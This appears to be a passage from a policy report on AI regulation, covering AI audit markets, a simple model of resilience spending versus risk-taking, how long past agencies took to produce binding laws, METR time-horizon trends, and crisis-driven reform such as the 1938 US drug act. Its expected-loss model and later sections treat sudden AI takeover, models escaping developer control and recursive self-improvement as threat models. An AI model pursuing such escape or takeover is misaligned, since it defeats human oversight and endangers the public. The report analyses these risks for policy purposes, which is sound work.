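Audit firms would gain customers from either Anthropic's bill or a stricter one, so we can't infer from their interest in selling audits which they would support. The history of accounting suggests that they may want compulsory audits without much supervision of auditors. Since the 1930s, US law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have their accounts audited, which gave accountants a permanent market. In 2000, their professional body and three of the five largest firms fought a proposal to limit the consulting work that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress imposed tougher limits and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

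So far, at least one AI assessment firm is asking for more supervision of assessors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI and cybersecurity assessments. In her Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises the White House accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent reviews of assessors' work. She addresses these proposals to the companies that signed the accord, which could adopt them without a law.

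Desai's advice to set minimum qualifications for auditors is sensible, but it also suits her firm. Schellman is already accredited, and the requirement would keep out some of its cheaper competitors. This fits Stigler's argument that firms seek regulation that limits competition, but here the firm's interest and the public's largely coincide, because developers would have fewer places to get an easy audit. Desai also warns that if assessments become too expensive, smaller developers will go without them.

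The people who evaluate advanced models have asked for more than Desai does. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for conditions like its own to be "standardized, codified, and enforced". Its signatories include the head of Transluce, an evaluation organisation, and staff from METR and SecureBio, both of which work with Anthropic. All of them signed in a personal capacity, not for their employers. But FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation whose chief executive also signed the letter, was itself among the 20 groups that asked the Senate for compulsory audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, publicly criticised Anthropic's draft for overriding state laws without creating a federal regime that could adapt.

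The signatories have experience assessing AI models or close ties to people who do, and some are arguing for binding rules that a leading developer opposes. This is the constituency that the capacity-building argument predicts. Company access helped build it, since nobody can learn to evaluate an unreleased model without seeing one. However, many of the signatories worked on AI safety before companies began to embed evaluators, so they may already have wanted regulation. The large consulting and accounting firms that enter the market because of the accord will be a better test of the argument, because they have no such history.

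Arvind Narayanan signed the letter too, although he and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions on AI models. Compulsory evaluation can evidently attract people who would oppose licensing, which makes it easier to pass, but the coalition might split over what to do when an auditor finds a dangerous model. The letter calls for evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board and to publish, but not for them to have the power to stop a release.

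The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A favourable audit might help a company reassure customers, judges and legislators even if the auditor had examined very little. The risk is greatest when the developer picks the auditor and sets its task. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all developers. Auditors would then keep their income after a critical report and have good reason to defend the regulator's budget.

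## Whether the gain in regulation outweighs added risk-taking and arrives in time

Even if defensive agencies and independent auditors make strict AI rules more likely, those rules have to remove more risk than the spending adds and take effect while there is still danger to reduce. A short calculation, original to this report, illustrates how these two conditions interact. Its inputs are guesses because nobody has measured most of them.

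### A simple model of the trade-off

Call the expected loss from AI 1 if a government makes no resilience investment. With the investment, the expected loss becomes:

(1 − d)(1 + c)(1 − q·s·r)

- d is the share of harm that the defences prevent.
- c is the rise in risky activity because people feel protected.
- q is the added probability of strict regulation.
- s is the share of risky activity that the regulation would remove.
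- r is the share of the danger period left when the regulation takes effect.

A result below 1 means that the investment reduces the expected loss.

In a sudden AI takeover, AI systems would seize control from people too quickly for anyone to respond. Vaccines and hardened power grids would presumably not stop it, so d is 0. Suppose that investment in resilience increases risky activity by 5 per cent and raises the chance of a strict law by 20 percentage points, and that the law would halve risky activity from the middle of the danger period onwards. A one-in-five chance of halving the increased activity for half the period removes 5 per cent of it on average, which slightly more than cancels the increase. If the law takes effect with only a fifth of the period left, the average reduction is 2 per cent, and the investment does net harm.

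The table keeps c at 0.05 and s at 0.5 throughout.

| Case | d | q | r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, law halfway through the period | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9975 |
| Takeover, law with a fifth of the period left | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.029 |
| Takeover, complacency makes a law less likely | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | about 1.08 |
| Misuse, law halfway through the period | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | about 0.70 |

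Misuse means people using AI to do harm, for example by attacking a hospital's computers. Defences that prevent 30 per cent of that harm are worth having even if no law follows. On their own, they would lower the expected loss to about 0.74, and the possible law would lower it only slightly further, to 0.70. Risky activity would have to rise by about 43 per cent to cancel the benefit of the defences.

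People who worry mainly about takeover therefore need the capacity-building argument to justify resilience investment because, in the model, a law is the investment's only benefit when the defences do nothing. Those who worry mainly about misuse can support the investment without that argument.

Defences that cannot stop a takeover can still lead developers to take more takeover risk. A company that releases a model sooner because banks are ready for cyberattacks also releases the model's other capabilities sooner, including any that could contribute to a takeover. If developers instead treated cyberattacks and takeover as separate risks, c would be 0 for takeover, and any increase in the chance of a law would make the investment worthwhile.

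The takeover results are sensitive to c. If c is 2 per cent instead of 5, the second row comes out at almost exactly 1. Nobody knows c that precisely, so the model can't show whether resilience investment raises or lowers the risk of takeover. It is more useful for estimating how late a law can take effect. With the inputs in the first row, the law has to take effect before about 52 per cent of the danger period has passed.

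The model spreads the danger evenly over time, which is probably wrong. If the danger doubled every year for five years, a law at the midpoint would come before about 85 per cent of it, and the first result would improve to 0.96. The model also treats its inputs as independent. Defences that stop most attacks prevent some of the disasters that persuade legislators to act, so a high d could lower q. A strict law might also drive developers abroad, which would lower s, and it would delay useful products, which the model leaves out. Finally, the model compares resilience investment with spending nothing, but a government could spend the same money on a regulator.

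### How long the earlier cases took

The model requires a date for the law as an input, and the earlier cases give some idea of how long a law takes. The table shows the number of years between a body starting work and a later binding rule in its field.

| Body and starting year | Later binding rule | Years between | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PulseNet, 1996 | US food safety act, 2011 | 15 | Tracing duties from July 2028 |
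| US biosecurity advisory board, 2004 | Ban on federal funding for the most dangerous pathogen research, 2026 | 22 | Partly in force |
| ENISA, 2004 | Cyber Resilience Act, 2024 | 20 | Fully from December 2027 |
| EU disease control agency, 2005 | Regulation on cross-border health threats, 2022 | 17 | In force |
| CISA, 2018 | Pipeline security directive, 2021 | 3 | From 2021 |
| CISA, 2018 | Incident-reporting act, 2022 | 4 | Awaiting CISA's final rule |
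| AISI, 2023 | None | 3 so far | |
| CAISI, 2023 | No general rule | 3 so far | |

California's Office of Emergency Services is missing because the reporting law itself gave the office its role in AI.

The table suggests that an agency founded today is unlikely to lead to a strict law within a few years unless something else speeds up the process. But the figures do not measure how long an agency needs to bring about a law, since PulseNet's staff never campaigned for one and the EU would probably have regulated insecure products even with a weaker ENISA. The rules also differ in strictness, as the EU health regulation binds only governments.

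In the first takeover case, a ten-year danger period would leave the law a little over five years to take effect, and a five-year period would leave it about two years and seven months. Only the two American cybersecurity rules, the pipeline directive and the 2022 act, came within five years of the agency's founding. The Transportation Security Administration could issue the directive without Congress, and companies still do not have to report incidents under the act.

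### How far AI could advance in the meantime

METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people doing them. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. AI agents then attempted the same tasks. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

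A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that an eight-hour horizon would not let a model do a professional's daily job. The test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR timed lacked the background knowledge an employee builds up.

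Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, they would grow 32-fold (five doublings) in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect, and about a thousandfold (ten doublings) in three years, which is how long AISI and CAISI have existed. The trend can't be meaningfully extrapolated over a period as long as the 15 years between PulseNet and the food safety act.

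The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time too.

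More seriously, the trend may not apply to real work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research and judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

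If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 33-fold gap between models' horizons on tests and on real work gives legislators about 18 extra months. They would have longer only if horizons on real work grew more slowly than horizons on tests. Naam finds that OpenAI's did between June and October 2026, but five months of data from one company are too little to show whether that will continue.

Progress could also speed up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026), gives a central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive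 self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. If he is right and that is when the greatest danger begins, a law on the usual timetable would come too late to prevent it.

These figures matter to legislators mainly because a law that takes effect in 18 months will apply to models very different from the ones its drafters had in mind. They don't measure danger directly. A model that writes software ten times as long isn't ten times as likely to help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

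### Whether prepared agencies shape the laws that follow a crisis

Legislatures can move much faster after a disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) reports that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises or scandals. If so, a defensive agency might do most of its good by being ready when one comes.

Disasters differ a lot in their political effects, though. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Birkland found that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

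Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires that the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. California's confidential incident reports can't meet that condition, however alarming they are. The attack on Hugging Face came much closer to meeting it, because OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews later research and finds that a single event often fails to produce new policy, which tends to follow an accumulation of similar events. Opportunities for new policy last only while the public and the media are paying attention, and many of the laws passed just give more money to existing institutions. Congress could therefore respond to an AI disaster by raising CISA's budget, which would increase investment in resilience without restricting developers.

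A crisis can also draw capacity away from other dangers. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises his finding that the shift to homeland security after the September 2001 attacks helped erode the government's ability to manage natural disasters, which became obvious when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. A large AI-enabled cyberattack might similarly pull money and staff away from biosecurity.

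Statistical evidence that disasters bring reform is weak even for defensive policy. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared 85 countries between 2007 and 2015 in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. Countries that had suffered more frequent or severe natural disasters than usual generally did not improve their disaster policies more than others did. The governments scored their own progress, which makes the data doubtful, and the study did not cover restrictions on industry. It found large differences between countries with similar experiences. Chile reported much more change than Japan, although both are rich and suffered comparable disasters by the researchers' measure. Something other than the disasters must explain that difference, and a prepared agency is one possibility.

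American drug regulation is the best historical test of that idea, because it led to a rule much like a licence for AI models. In the early 1930s the FDA wanted a stronger law than the one it had enforced since 1906. Its staff exhibited harmful products that were legal to sell, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a tonic containing radium. According to FDA's *Part II*, the resulting bill stalled in Congress for five years. In 1937 a company sold a new drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous solvent it had not tested. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it in June 1938, requiring companies to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

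The FDA's own history credits public outcry with getting the bill passed. Daniel Carpenter gives more credit to the officials. In Asterisk's account of his argument, the sulfanilamide deaths received limited news coverage, and the FDA had already been seeking the power to approve drugs. The agency and its allies in Congress then shaped how the public understood the crisis. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of Carpenter's book on the FDA, describes the same record more critically, as officials exploiting opportunities to expand their influence.

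An earlier poisoning partly supports Carpenter's side. Around 1930, contaminated ginger extract, which people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed thousands of Americans. An association of victims claimed 30,000 members and unsuccessfully sought federal compensation. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* records that public policy did not change. The disaster injured far more people than sulfanilamide later killed, but no reform bill was waiting in Congress. The victims also got less sympathy than poisoned children, because their neighbours, and often the victims themselves, blamed their drinking. With only two poisonings to compare, we can't separate the effect of the bill from the effect of sympathy.

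The FDA's five-year wait shows that it needed a disaster to get its law, and the ginger poisoning suggests that a disaster may achieve nothing if no bill is ready. The officials' preparation probably had its largest effect on the content of the 1938 act, which covered every new drug, not just poisonous solvents. The FDA was also better placed than AISI and CAISI because it was already a regulator and had learned from enforcing the 1906 law where it failed.

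Even if good defences prevent the disasters that lead to laws, a country can learn from disasters elsewhere, provided that somebody explains how close it came to a similar one. In the early 1960s Frances Oldham Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. The United States largely escaped the harm, yet Congress gave the FDA more power in 1962.

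### Ways to shorten the delay

The model includes only the added chance of a law. Capacity could also bring forward a law that would have passed anyway, which may reduce the expected loss more. Suppose that without any investment there is an even chance of a strict law, but it would take effect with only a fifth of the danger period left. If trained staff and a finished draft brought it forward to the midpoint, the average cut in risky activity would rise from 5 to 12.5 per cent. Even after a 5 per cent rise in risk-taking, the expected loss from takeover would fall by about 3 per cent. In the model's first case, raising the chance of a law by 20 percentage points cut the loss by only 0.25 per cent.

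The quickest method is to give an agency emergency powers before it needs them. A clear legal power let the Transportation Security Administration act on pipelines within weeks, while the rule for water utilities failed without one. Emergency powers over AI would need clear criteria, or they would produce more orders as unpredictable as the one against Mythos. They would also need limits, because a backlash like the one against American health officials after COVID-19 would make later regulation less likely, the equivalent of a negative q. The July version of the FRONTIER Act offers a model because it sets time limits on orders and provides a right to a hearing.

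Governments can also draft laws in advance, as Britain did with the influenza bill that became the basis for its Coronavirus Act. For AI, the three bills in Congress and California's November recommendations could serve the same purpose even if legislators reject them at first. But drafts on AI become outdated quickly. California's definition of a reportable incident failed to cover the Hugging Face attack, about seven months after reporting began. A draft would stay useful longer if it set the regulator's powers and let the regulator update the definitions and thresholds. Companies can prepare drafts too, as Anthropic has, and a legislature in a hurry may adopt whichever draft is ready.

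Hiring is slower, but Britain did it quickly. AISI and its predecessor grew from one full-time researcher to more than 30 technical staff in 11 months, less than the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait. An American office might struggle to match that pace, since its recruits may have to wait for security clearances, as CISA's have. Congress could fund the posts before it settles the regulator's duties, or move people from an existing agency, as it did when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. CAISI's staff would be the obvious choice, if they are still there when a law passes.
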